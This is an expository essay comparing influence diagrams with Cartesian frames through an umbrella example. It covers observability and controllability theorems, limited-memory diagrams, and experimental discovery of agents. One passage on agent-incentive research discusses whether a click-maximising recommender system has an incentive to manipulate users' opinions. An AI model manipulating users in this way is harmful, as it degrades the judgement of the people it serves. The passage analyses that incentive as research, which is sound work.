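# Observation and control in Cartesian frames and in influence diagrams

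## One decision written as a diagram and as a table

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for uncertain quantities, choices and payoffs, and its arrows show what depends on what and what the decision maker knows when choosing. A Cartesian frame is a table with one row for each way an agent can choose to be and one column for each way everything else can be. Each cell contains the world that results. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis and, according to Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), were invented in the mid-1970s, when a single drawing replaced awkward work with decision trees. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented Cartesian frames in October 2020 in a series of online posts beginning with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*.

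Influence diagrams and Cartesian frames both concern what an agent knows when it acts and what its action can change. In an influence diagram, the modeller states this information directly by drawing arrows. A Cartesian frame is a table with no arrows, so the modeller has to work out from the pattern of cells which facts the agent can observe and which it can control. If the two describe the same thing, it ought to be possible to write out a diagram as a table and then recover the arrows from the table. It is not obvious in advance how much of the diagram can be recovered this way.

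One example is enough for both sets of definitions. Someone going out has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and the day will be either rainy or sunny. In one version she decides without looking out of the window, and in the other she looks first.

### The diagram

An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes connected by arrows, where following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. The textbook section *Sequential Decisions* gives the usual conventions. Ovals are chance nodes, which stand for things the decision maker does not choose. Rectangles are decision nodes, and a diamond is the utility node, which stands for how good the result is. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y.

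The meaning of an arrow depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node means that the node's probabilities depend on the parent, and an arrow into the utility node means that the payoff depends on the parent. An arrow into a decision node means instead that the decision maker will know the parent's value when deciding. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls such an arrow an information link and calls the parents of a decision its observations.

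With round brackets for chance, square brackets for decisions and angle brackets for utility, the two versions of the story look like this:

```
She does not look:

(Weather) --------> <Utility> <-------- [Umbrella]


She looks first:

(Weather) --------> <Utility> <-------- [Umbrella]
    |                                       ^
    |                                       |
    +---------------------------------------+
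```

The second drawing differs from the first only by an added arrow, the information link from Weather to Umbrella. Neither drawing has an arrow from Umbrella to Weather, since carrying an umbrella does not cause rain.

*Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* (2013) states explicitly that an information link gives the decision maker knowledge without obliging her to use it. She may see rain and still leave the umbrella at home. The link changes the set of policies available to her. A policy for a decision is a rule that gives an action for every combination of values of the decision's parents. When Umbrella has no parents, there is only one (empty) combination, so a policy is just an action, and the two policies are to carry the umbrella or not. When Weather is a parent, a policy must give an action for rain and an action for sun, so there are four policies: always carry, never carry,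 carry only in rain, and carry only in sun. A yes-or-no decision with n yes-or-no parents has 2ⁿ combinations and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) policies, so three such parents give 256.

The diagram is usually used to find the best policy, which requires probabilities and utilities. *Sequential Decisions* puts the probability of rain at 0.3. Its utilities are 100 for a dry day without the umbrella, 20 for a dry day with it, 70 for a wet day with it and 0 for a wet day without. If she does not look, carrying the umbrella has expected utility 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 35 and leaving it has 0.7 × 100 = 70, so she should leave it. If she looks first, she can carry it only in rain, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91. In the textbook's own version, the agent sees only a forecast of "sunny", "cloudy" or "rainy", which is sometimes wrong. The best of the eight policies is to take the umbrella only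 when the forecast is "rainy", and its expected utility is 77, between the 70 for not looking and the 91 for looking.

### The table

In the lecture slides *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) defines a Cartesian frame over a set W of worlds as a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is the set of options, E is the set of environment states, and the dot is a rule that gives one world a·e for each option a and environment state e. A later paper for philosophers, also titled *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), presents this as a generalisation of the ordinary decision matrix of decision theory, which has the agent's acts down the side, the states of nature along the top and outcomes in the cells.

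An option is a whole way the agent can choose to be, so it will often be a policy rather than a single action such as picking up an umbrella. The cells contain worlds, with no indication of how good any of them is.

In the umbrella story there are four worlds. Write ur for the world in which she has the umbrella and it rains, us for umbrella and sun, nr for no umbrella and rain, and ns for no umbrella and sun. If she does not look outside, the frame is a 2-by-2 table, C₁:

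| C₁ | r (rain) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| **u** (carry) | ur | us |
| **n** (do not carry) | nr | ns |

If she looks first, she has two further options. Garrabrant writes them u↔r, for carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains, and u↔s, for carrying it exactly when the sun is out. The frame is now a 4-by-2 table, C₂:

| C₂ | r (rain) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |
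| **u↔r** | ur | ns |
| **u↔s** | nr | us |

All the rows of C₂ have the same status, so the table gives no reason to treat u and n as the real choices and the two lower rows as policies she builds out of them. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that one could equally well take "match the weather" and "go against the weather" as the basic choices, and then always carrying the umbrella looks like a complicated conditional plan. The diagram does fix the basic choices, because the decision node has the values "carry" and "do not carry" and everything else is a function into those values.

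### Ensurable, preventable, controllable, observable

An event is a set of worlds. Rain is the event {ur, nr}, carrying the umbrella is {ur, us}, and getting wet is {nr}. The four worlds give sixteen events, including the empty event ∅, which never happens, and the whole set W, which always happens. Garrabrant's definitions classify these events by what the agent can do about them.

An event S is *ensurable* if some row lies wholly inside it. By choosing that row the agent makes S happen, whatever the environment state turns out to be. It is *preventable* if some row lies wholly outside it, and *controllable* if it is both. In symbols:

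Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a ∈ A with a·e ∈ S for every e ∈ E}

Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a ∈ A with a·e ∉ S for every e ∈ E}

Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C)

An event is therefore preventable exactly when its complement is ensurable, so the other two lists can be worked out from a list of the ensurable events. An agent that can ensure S can also ensure any event that S implies.

In C₁ the row u is the event {ur, us} and the row n is the event {nr, ns}. The ensurable events are these two and every event that contains either of them, seven in all. The preventable events are the seven complements of these. Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are both ensurable and preventable, so she controls only whether she has an umbrella. She can prevent getting wet by carrying the umbrella, but she cannot ensure getting wet, because the sun may shine.

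In C₂ the two new rows make {ur, ns} and {nr, us} ensurable. Each is the other's complement, so both are also preventable, and therefore controllable. The event {ur, ns} means that her choice about the umbrella suits the weather. She can ensure or prevent this if she looks first, but not otherwise.

Observability has a less obvious definition. An event S is *observable* if for any two options a and b, the agent also has an option that acts as a where S holds and as b where it does not. The idea is that to observe something is to be able to let one's behaviour depend on it, in any way at all. Write if(S, a, b) for the set of options that follow the plan "a if S, otherwise b":

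if(S, a, b) = {c ∈ A : for every e ∈ E, if c·e ∈ S then c·e = a·e, and if c·e ∉ S then c·e = b·e}

Obs(C) = {S ⊆ W : if(S, a, b) is non-empty for all a, b ∈ A}

The condition on S applies to c·e, the world that the new option produces, not to the worlds that a or b would have produced.

Rain, the event {ur, nr}, is not observable in C₁. If it were, then for a = u and b = n the table would have a row with the entries ur and ns, for carrying the umbrella in rain and leaving it at home in sun, and C₁ has no such row. The only observable events in C₁ are the trivial ones, ∅ and W, which pass the test because the plan "a if W, otherwise b" is simply a. Rain is observable in C₂ because, for every a and b, the table has a row with a's entry in the first column and b's entry in the second. The first column offers ur or nr, the second offers us or ns, and the four rows of C₂ are all four combinations.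 Sun, the complement of rain, is therefore observable too, as are the trivial events. The other twelve events are not observable in C₂, because each of them depends in at least one column on what she chooses, and she cannot base a choice on something that the choice itself determines. For the same reason, no event is both observable and controllable in either table.

| | C₁: she does not look | C₂: she looks first |
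|---|---|---|
| **Ensurable** | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, all four events of three worlds, W | the same, and {ur, ns}, {nr, us} |
| **Preventable** | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, all four events of one world, ∅ | the same, and {ur, ns}, {nr, us} |
| **Controllable** | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} |
| **Observable** | ∅, W | ∅, {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, W |

The extra arrow in the diagram corresponds to two extra rows in the table, and these rows change both of the bottom lines. Rain becomes observable. The number of controllable events also doubles, because she can now control whether her choice of umbrella matches the weather. Looking out of the window gives her no new control over the weather or the umbrella separately.

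### From the diagram to the table

The table for the umbrella case was easy to write down by inspection. A general translation needs a little more care because every cell of a frame must hold exactly one world. In an influence diagram with probabilities at its chance nodes, the decision maker's policy does not determine a single world, so the randomness has to go into the columns.

Everitt and colleagues do this with a structural causal influence model ("structural influence model" for short), which they use to study the incentives of machine learning systems. The model adds three things to an influence diagram. First, each variable V has its own noise variable, which stands for everything the diagram leaves out. Second, each variable other than a decision has a function that computes its value from the values of its parents and its noise. Third, the model has a probability distribution over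 the noise variables, which are independent of one another. A decision has no function until the agent supplies one by choosing a policy. Once the policy and the noise values are fixed, nothing random remains, and one can compute the variables in order, parents first.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the arrows represent cause and effect, which arrows in influence diagrams in general need not do. The translation depends on this assumption because the rows of a frame are alternatives open to the agent in the same circumstances. The cells of a column therefore show what would happen under each alternative, which can't be determined from a diagram that shows only correlations.

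From a structural influence model, then, build a frame as follows.

- The options A are the deterministic policies, one row for each.
- The environment states E are the settings of the background noise, one column for each.
- The worlds W are the full assignments of values to the chance and decision variables.
- The cell π·ε, for a policy π and a noise setting ε, is the assignment that comes out when one runs the functions with that policy and that noise.

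For the umbrella, let the noise behind Weather have two values, r and s, and let the function for Weather copy the noise. In the first diagram, Umbrella has no parents, so there are two policies, and the result is C₁. In the second diagram, there are four policies, and the result is C₂. For example, in the cell at row u↔r and column s, the noise s makes Weather sun, and the policy then maps sun to "do not carry", so the entry is ns.

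The worlds must include the decisions. If W recorded only the weather, the rows of C₁ would be identical and she would have no control over anything. *Sequential Decisions* also defines a possible world as a value for every random variable and every decision variable. The translation's restriction to deterministic policies, however, is optional. Everitt and colleagues give the decision its own noise variable, which allows random policies.

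A model with several decisions can be written as a table in the same way, with one row for each policy. A policy then consists of one function for each decision. *Sequential Decisions* gives an example in which an agent hears a report of people leaving a building, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call the fire department. There are 4 possible functions for the first decision and 2⁸ for the second, so the frame would have 1,024 rows.

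C₁ and C₂ leave out two parts of the model, the utility and the probability distribution over the noise. The payoffs of 100, 20, 70 and 0 are easy to restore by attaching a number to each world, as long as the payoff depends only on the variables that the worlds record. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes how to turn a frame into the payoff table of a game in this way. Leaving out the probabilities considerably limits what the table can express, because the column for rain is the same whether the chance of rain is 0.3 or one in a million. Influence models do not always require a complete distribution either. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the structural model for use in economics and allows some variables without parents to have no distribution, which makes those variables much like the columns of a frame.

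The causal model also supports interventions, which have no separate notation in a frame. An intervention on a variable X, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. In the umbrella model, do(Weather = rain) makes it rain under both settings of the noise, so a decision maker who looks out of the window will see rain and act on it.

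### Merging identical rows and columns

The translation can produce a table with repetitions, as in the textbook's forecast example. The decision maker sees one of three forecasts, and the model gives the probability of each in wet and in dry weather. To make the model structural, these probabilities must be replaced by noise. One way is to let the noise determine in advance which forecast is issued if it rains and which if it stays dry. The noise then has 3 × 3 = 9 settings and the weather has 2, so the frame has 18 columns. It has 8 rows.

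Only six of the columns are distinct, however, one for each pair of weather and forecast. In a column where it rains, the forecast that would have gone out in dry weather doesn't affect any cell, so the columns fall into groups of three with identical entries. A dial with twenty equally likely positions would also work, since all the textbook's forecast probabilities are multiples of 0.05. It would give 40 columns, again with only six distinct.

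Garrabrant and colleagues argue that such repetitions are inessential, because two acts that lead to the same outcome in every state are the same act as far as the agent is concerned. They call two options a and b equivalent if a·e = b·e for every e, and two environment states e and f equivalent if a·e = a·f for every a. Keeping one row from each group of equivalent options and one column from each group of equivalent states gives the *biextensional collapse* of the frame. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their collapses are the same table apart from the names and order of the rows and columns. The 18-column frame and the 40-column frame are equivalent in this sense, and both collapse to a table of 8 rows and 6 columns.

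Merging duplicate rows and columns does not affect the four definitions. Each definition depends on rows and columns only through the worlds in their cells, so a second copy of a row or column cannot change whether an event is ensurable, preventable or observable. In the forecast frame, both before and after merging, "the forecast is rainy" is observable and rain is not, because an agent whose policy depends only on the forecast cannot carry the umbrella in all the wet columns and none of the dry ones. Merging does remove the record of which forecast would have been issued had the weather been different. The definitions don't use that record, but anyone who wants to intervene on the weather in the original model needs it.

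Whether two rows count as copies also depends on how finely W describes the world. Suppose she can carry the umbrella in her left hand or her right. If the worlds in W don't specify which hand she uses, the two options give identical rows, which merge into the single row u. If they do, the rows differ in every cell, and she controls one more thing.

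## The case for stating information and intervention in the model

The translation from diagram to table relied on what the modeller had already put into the diagram: that Umbrella is a decision, that it has no effect on the weather and, in the second version, that the decision maker looks out of the window first. People who work with influence diagrams see nothing wrong with this. What someone will know when she chooses, and what her choice can affect, are facts about her situation, and a person familiar with it can usually state them. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of a paper from 1984, presented the diagram as a formal description for computers that is also "easily understood by people in all walks of life". An expert who has never worked with a probability formula can still object to an arrow in the diagram.

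### What each arrow commits the modeller to

Shachter points out in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that a decision depends, in one sense, on everything in the diagram, since all the probabilities and payoffs bear on which choice is best. But an information link shows only what the decision maker will have observed.

Because these arrows are separate from the others, a modeller can describe the world in one order and the decision maker's observations in another. Shachter's example is someone choosing a holiday activity after seeing a long-range weather forecast. A modeller would naturally draw the arrow from Weather to Forecast and ask how often the forecaster gets good and bad weather right. But the decision maker sees the forecast before she chooses and the weather only afterwards. A decision tree has to follow the order in which she learns things, so the modeller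 must first work out the probability of each kind of weather given each forecast. With an influence diagram, the modeller can enter the judgements about the forecaster's accuracy directly.

The modeller can also change what the agent knows without changing the rest of the model. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, note that only the non-decision nodes carry probabilities, so adding or removing an information link leaves those probabilities unchanged. In the umbrella example, 70 and 91 came from the same weather and payoffs, so the difference of 21 is what looking out of the window is worth to her. Designers can use this to compare systems before building them. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades, and an applicant's race affects which high school they attended. If the predictor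 has the high school as an input, a path of arrows leads from race to the prediction. Removing that information link leaves no such path, so changing an applicant's race in the model cannot change the prediction.

Most of a diagram's firm commitments are in its missing arrows. An arrow from X to Y allows Y to depend on X, though the numbers may make that dependence zero. A missing arrow rules out direct dependence whatever the numbers are. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls these commitments "negative causal assertions". In his example, farmers use a soil fumigant against eelworms in oat fields. The diagram has no arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the oat yield, which means that those eelworms affect the crop only through the conditions that follow treatment, an assumption an agronomist might well dispute.

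Shachter gives a case where a wrong assumption of this kind was expensive. The accepted model of bidding for contracts, published in 1956, included the assumption that once a company knows its own bid, its rivals' bids provide no more information about the contract's value. A diagram would show this as a missing arrow between the contract's value and the rivals' bids. The assumption was hard to see in the mathematics of the original model, and it remained accepted until 1971, when Capen, Clapp and Campbell analysed bidding patterns that had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases. In their corrected model, the contract's value influences every company's bid, so winning is a sign that a company has bid too much.

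A modeller can assess arrows one at a time only if the pieces of the model are separable. Pearl thinks they are, because each variable, together with its parents, stands for a mechanism that works independently of the others. The eelworm model has seven equations, one for each variable. One equation describes how the farmers' choice of whether to fumigate depends on last year's eelworms. An experimenter who decides which plots to fumigate replaces that equation and keeps the other six. This is the same replacement as do(Weather = rain) in the umbrella model, and it gives an arrow a meaning that experiments can test.

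Probabilities alone would not supply that meaning. Shachter compares two networks for a vehicle with a petrol gauge. In the first, the tank affects both the gauge and the success of the mission. In the second, the gauge affects the tank and the tank affects the mission. Both fit exactly the same probabilities, but the second implies that pushing the needle could fill the tank. In his historical note *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, Pearl writes that early influence diagrams had a mild influence on automated reasoning research because features such as modularity and explicit independence lacked a formal basis. The case for treating arrows as primitives is therefore stronger for the later causal diagrams than for the ones Howard and Matheson first drew.

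### Remembering and forgetting

With several decisions, one traditional convention weakens the rule that a missing arrow is a claim. Under the *no-forgetting* condition, the decision maker remembers every earlier decision and everything she knew when she made it. Shachter writes it as

Pa(dᵢ) = Pa(dᵢ₋₁) ∪ {dᵢ₋₁} ∪ Wᵢ

where Pa(dᵢ) is the set of parents of the i-th decision and Wᵢ is the set of variables she observes between the previous decision and this one. Modellers usually leave out the arrows that this formula implies, to keep the drawing readable. In Shachter's medical example, a patient who may have herpes encephalitis decides whether to have a biopsy, and later whether to take a drug that has serious side effects. If the modeller forgets to draw the arrow from the first decision to the second, the reader supplies it. A missing information link may then mean only that the link was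 too obvious to draw.

Lauritzen and Nilsson's *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001) dropped the condition. In its *limited-memory influence diagrams*, a decision's parents are exactly the variables that the decision maker knows and takes into account. In the paper's example, a vet tests a breeder's pig for a disease once a month for three months, and after each test the breeder decides whether to pay 100 Danish kroner for an injection. In the fourth month he sells the pig, for an expected 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is not. The test detects the disease in 80 per cent of sick pigs and gives the right answer for 90 per cent of healthy ones, so earlier results would help him. The example has two versions, one in which he remembers all the results and one in which he keeps no records for individual pigs and knows only the current month's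 result.

The two versions give tables of very different sizes. If the breeder remembers everything, his third decision has five yes-or-no parents, and the three decisions together have 2² × 2⁸ × 2³² = 2⁴² policies, or about 4.4 trillion rows. Most of these are duplicates, because his earlier policies already fix what he did after each test result, and merging them leaves 16,384 rows. If he keeps no records, each decision has one parent and four possible policies, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rows. A missing arrow now means that he has no record of the earlier result or decision. The previous section used the same convention to translate diagrams into tables.

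*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013) converts diagrams from the old convention to the new one by drawing an arrow into each decision from every earlier decision and from the parents of those earlier decisions. The conversion loses no information, and a reader no longer has to know which convention the modeller used. However, Lauritzen and Nilsson say that finding the best strategy in a limited-memory diagram, which allows for forgetful agents, is in general prohibitively hard. Their method improves one policy at a time and stops when no single change helps, so it may miss a better strategy.

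Limited-memory diagrams also drop the requirement that all decisions follow one fixed order, which Howard and Matheson called the single decision maker condition. In *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, Khaled and Hansen (2013) explain that these diagrams can therefore represent a team whose members don't know all of one another's decisions. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2001) introduced diagrams of games for agents with different aims. They call one decision strategically relevant to another if whoever makes the second must consider the rule used at the first to choose well. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) add in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that such a diagram is often more compact than the game tree.

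### Finding the decisions by experiment

So far the modeller has always known in advance which variables to draw and which of them are decisions. But Shachter's examples show that whether a variable is a decision depends on whose decision problem the diagram represents. Treatment is a decision in a diagram for a patient who takes a screening test, but it is a chance node in a diagram for the health provider deciding whether to offer the test, because someone else chooses the treatment. In a machine learning system with several components, it may be unclear which component, if any, is choosing anything. A critic can fairly object that the modeller has to assume what a theory of agency ought to explain.

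In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) accept that modellers often assume the causal model without much justification, but they argue that one can find the decisions by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

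In their smallest example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node for its *mechanism*, the rule by which the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the slipping probability, and the mechanism of its direction is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter varies one mechanism, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether the remaining one responds. A *mechanised causal graph* records these responses as arrows between mechanisms. The mouse must have a chance to learn of each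 change, for instance over many trials. If someone pushes it sideways on only one trial, its decision rule has no time to adapt.

| Change to the mouse's world | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Slips the wrong way with probability 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
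| Position no longer affects finding cheese | Same as left | Same as right | Neither, whatever the ice is like |
| Chosen direction no longer affects position | Same as left | Same as right | Neither, wherever the cheese is |

The second and third rows show that the mouse's decision rule responds to both the cheese and the ice. The last two rows show that the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a means to it. The mouse stops responding to the ice once its position has no bearing on the cheese, and it stops responding to the cheese when its choice no longer affects anything. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms *terminal* if it represents a response like the one to the cheese. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and the variable whose mechanism the arrow comes from is a utility.

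The same kind of experiment finds the information links. The experimenter imposes a decision rule that uses everything available to the decision, then varies the other variables one by one to see which of them change the decision. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the whole diagram under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed way, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. These conditions are hard to meet for a person or a company, but more realistic for software in a simulator.

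The method has caught mistakes by experienced modellers. Everitt and colleagues had proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and concluded from its diagram that the system had no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether it has this incentive depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended posts will change the predictions and then the system's policy. The original diagram looks the same whether or not the model is fitted this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only when the mechanisms of non-decision variables don't respond to other mechanisms. This concession means that a modeller can draw every arrow between the variables correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about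 the agent.

The procedure fails in some simple cases. When a human and a robot share one utility, it labels all their decisions as belonging to a single agent. When an agent's decision affects another agent's utility but not its own, it labels that decision as a chance node. Kenton and colleagues left both problems to later work. The 2026 extension by Benthall and Lujan allows some variables to have no probability distribution, but that change alone fixes neither problem.

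Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on where the experimenter draws its boundary. If a heater starts to cool the room, an existing thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

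None of this tells the modeller which variables to start with. Kenton and colleagues say that a variable counts as a decision only relative to the other variables in the model, and that if the modeller leaves out a decision, the procedure labels its children as decisions instead. Suppose a model of the umbrella story omits the umbrella and records only whether she gets wet and how comfortable she is. The procedure then labels getting wet as her decision, although in both tables of the previous section she can prevent it but cannot ensure it. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that the modeller knows how to measure and set, and making sure that no value of one variable rules out a value of another.

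## The case for deriving observation and control from the agent's options

Kenton and colleagues can test which variables are decisions, but only after someone has chosen the variables. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant objects that the usual models of agency assume one way of dividing the world into variables and offer no way of switching to another. These models also treat "agent" and "environment" as basic, with a simple, stable exchange of inputs and outputs between them. One example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a general-purpose learning agent. AIXI stands outside the world it acts on, whereas a real agent is part of the world, and the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world is often unclear.

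### Starting from free choice

When someone says "yes", her output might be the way she moves her mouth or the word she utters, and a modeller who specifies outputs has to choose one. Garrabrant instead collects all the facts that the agent can force to be true. If every entry in the row for saying "yes" includes both the mouth movement and the word, both are ensurable, and the modeller doesn't have to choose between them. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their picture of free choice fits Richard Jeffrey's standard definition of an act, a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases".

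In the theory, three things are basic: the agent's freedom to choose between options, a collection of ways those options could lead to world histories, and a notion of when two histories count as the same. Garrabrant wants to derive inputs, outputs and time from these, and hopes the derived notions will depend less on exactly where the modeller draws the agent's boundary.

The modeller still has to draw a boundary between agent and environment when deciding what the rows are. Garrabrant accepts this, and the name "Cartesian" refers to Descartes's separation of the soul from the physical world. But each boundary now belongs to one table, and a modeller can build many tables over the same worlds. Swapping the rows and columns of C₁ makes the weather the agent, and it then controls whether it rains. Rohin Shah, a researcher then at DeepMind, gives a more natural example in the Alignment Newsletter.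 If a sports team is the agent, its environment is the field and the other team, but if the agent is a single player, the environment also includes that player's teammates. Both tables contain the same worlds, so one can compare what the player controls with what the team controls.

### Two models for the derivation

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* compares the project to asking how much of a game's extensive form can be recovered from its normal form. The extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. The normal form is a table of strategies and payoffs, and turning the tree into the table is routine.

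The example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide some money with a responder. The responder either accepts the division or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. Here the proposer can offer 6 or 3 out of 12. Each cell gives the proposer's payoff and then the responder's.

| Responder's strategy | Offer 6 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either offer | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
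| Accept only 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Accept only 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| Refuse both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Even without the labels, one can still recover part of the tree from the matrix. Each column has two different entries, and the four rows are the four ways of choosing one entry from each column, just as in C₂. One would expect this pattern if the responder hears the offer before answering.

The other comparison is with Judea Pearl's work on causation, in which he infers a causal diagram from a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values of the variables. Suppose rain and sprinkler use are independent over the whole year, but on days when the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. The simplest diagram with this pattern has arrows from both rain and sprinkler into the wet grass. The inference doesn't always succeed.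 For example, Shachter's two petrol-gauge networks fit the same probabilities but have different arrows.

According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Cartesian frames are formally closer to games, but the comparison with Pearl better explains the motive for them. Pearl derives something like time and causation from an object that has neither, and Garrabrant hopes to do the same for agency. But Pearl's method begins with a list of variables, whereas Garrabrant wants to begin with a bare set of worlds and derive the variables, perhaps in several incompatible ways. This might help with cases that have no natural order of moves, such as two agents who each decide by predicting what the other will do. This was an aspiration in 2020, and the results in the opening post are more modest.

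### What follows from the definitions

Ensurable events stay ensurable when enlarged, and preventable events stay preventable when reduced. A controllable event may stop being controllable when enlarged or reduced. In C₂ she controls both {ur, us}, the event that she has the umbrella, and {ur, ns}, the event that her choice matches the weather. Their union is {ur, us, ns}, the event that she stays dry. She can ensure this event but not prevent it, because she can't get wet if the sun shines.

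Observable events combine more freely. If S and T are observable, so are "not S", "S or T" and "S and T". Swapping the two options in the definition shows this for "not S". For "S or T", given any options a and b, some option c follows the plan "a if S, otherwise b", because S is observable. Because T is observable, some option d follows the plan "a if T, otherwise c". Where T holds, d acts as a. Where T does not hold, d acts as c, which acts as a if S holds and as b otherwise. So d follows the plan "a if S or T, otherwise b". The case of "S and T" follows from the other two.

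In Cartesian frames, observability covers both what an agent senses and what it could work out from that, which models of agents usually separate. For example, an agent that observes whether it is raining and whether it is cold also observes whether it is both raining and cold.

All four properties survive if one deletes columns, since an option that works in every column works in fewer. Adding rows also leaves the ensurable, preventable and controllable events in place, because the old rows are still available. Observable events are different. Here is the umbrella table built up one row at a time:

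| Options she has | Is rain observable? |
|---|---|
| u | Yes: the only plan is "u if rain, otherwise u" |
| u, n | No: no row for "u if rain, otherwise n" |
| u, n, u↔r | No: no row for "n if rain, otherwise u" |
| u, n, u↔r, u↔s | Yes |

Each new option creates new plans, and the agent needs a row for each of them. In this example she can get the observable back by acquiring still more options, but that isn't always possible. If C₂ gets a fifth row in which she carries the umbrella and seeds the clouds, the entry in that row is ur in both columns. Rain is then no longer observable, and adding more rows can't make it observable again.

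### Why nobody observes what they control

The cloud-seeding row does permanent damage because of a lemma about columns: *if S is observable, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it.*

To prove this, suppose that some column e contains worlds both inside and outside S. Then there is an option a with a·e outside S and an option b with b·e inside S. If S is observable, some option c follows the plan "a if S, otherwise b". If c·e is in S, c must act as a in this column, so c·e = a·e, which is outside S. If c·e is outside S, c must act as b, so c·e = b·e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such c.

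Shah compares the plan to the sentence "this sentence is false", and reads the lemma as requiring the environment to have complete control over whatever the agent observes. This condition is necessary for observability but not sufficient. In C₁, the environment has complete control over whether it rains, but rain is still not observable.

The lemma also gives an odd result for the ultimatum game if the "worlds" are only the pairs of payoffs. The pair (0, 0) occurs in both columns, so an observable event must contain both columns whole or omit both. The responder can then observe only trivial events, despite hearing the offer. If the worlds also include the offer and the answer, the offer is observable.

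The main theorem is that *in a frame with at least one column, no event is both observable and controllable.* If S is controllable, one row lies wholly inside S and another wholly outside. Any column crosses both rows, so it contains a world in S and a world outside S. By the lemma, S is therefore not observable.

The condition about columns excludes the degenerate case of a table with rows but no columns. Such a table has no environment states, so any claim about "every environment state" is trivially true, and every event is both observable and controllable. Garrabrant (2020) uses an equivalent definition of observability in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* to prove a slightly stronger version of the result, in which such tables are the only exceptions.

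If an event S is both observable and ensurable, then the whole table is in S. Since S is ensurable, some row lies wholly inside S, so every column has at least one world in S. By the lemma, every column then lies wholly inside S. The agent can therefore "ensure" S only in the sense that S will happen whatever the agent does.

Influence diagrams have a similar restriction, because an information link from a variable that the decision affects back to the decision would create a loop. The modeller accepts the ban on loops before drawing anything. In a frame, the column lemma shows that the restriction follows from the definition of observing, without any rule about loops or mention of time. This is probably the best evidence for Garrabrant's approach, and *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes it as a hint that what an agent observes comes, in some sense, before what it controls.

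### The bystander and the all-powerful agent

The same theorem has uncomfortable consequences at the extremes. Take the four worlds of the umbrella story and give the agent a single option, leaving both the weather and the umbrella to the environment:

| C₄ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the only option** | ur | nr | us | ns |

Or give everything to the agent and leave the environment a single state:

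| C₅ | the only state |
|---|---|
| **1** | ur |
| **2** | nr |
| **3** | us |
| **4** | ns |

The agent of C₄ is a bystander and the agent of C₅ is all-powerful. Of the sixteen events, they have the following:

| | Bystander (C₄) | All-powerful agent (C₅) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ensurable** | W only | all 15 except ∅ |
| **Preventable** | ∅ only | all 15 except W |
| **Controllable** | none | 14, all except ∅ and W |
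| **Observable** | all 16 | ∅ and W only |

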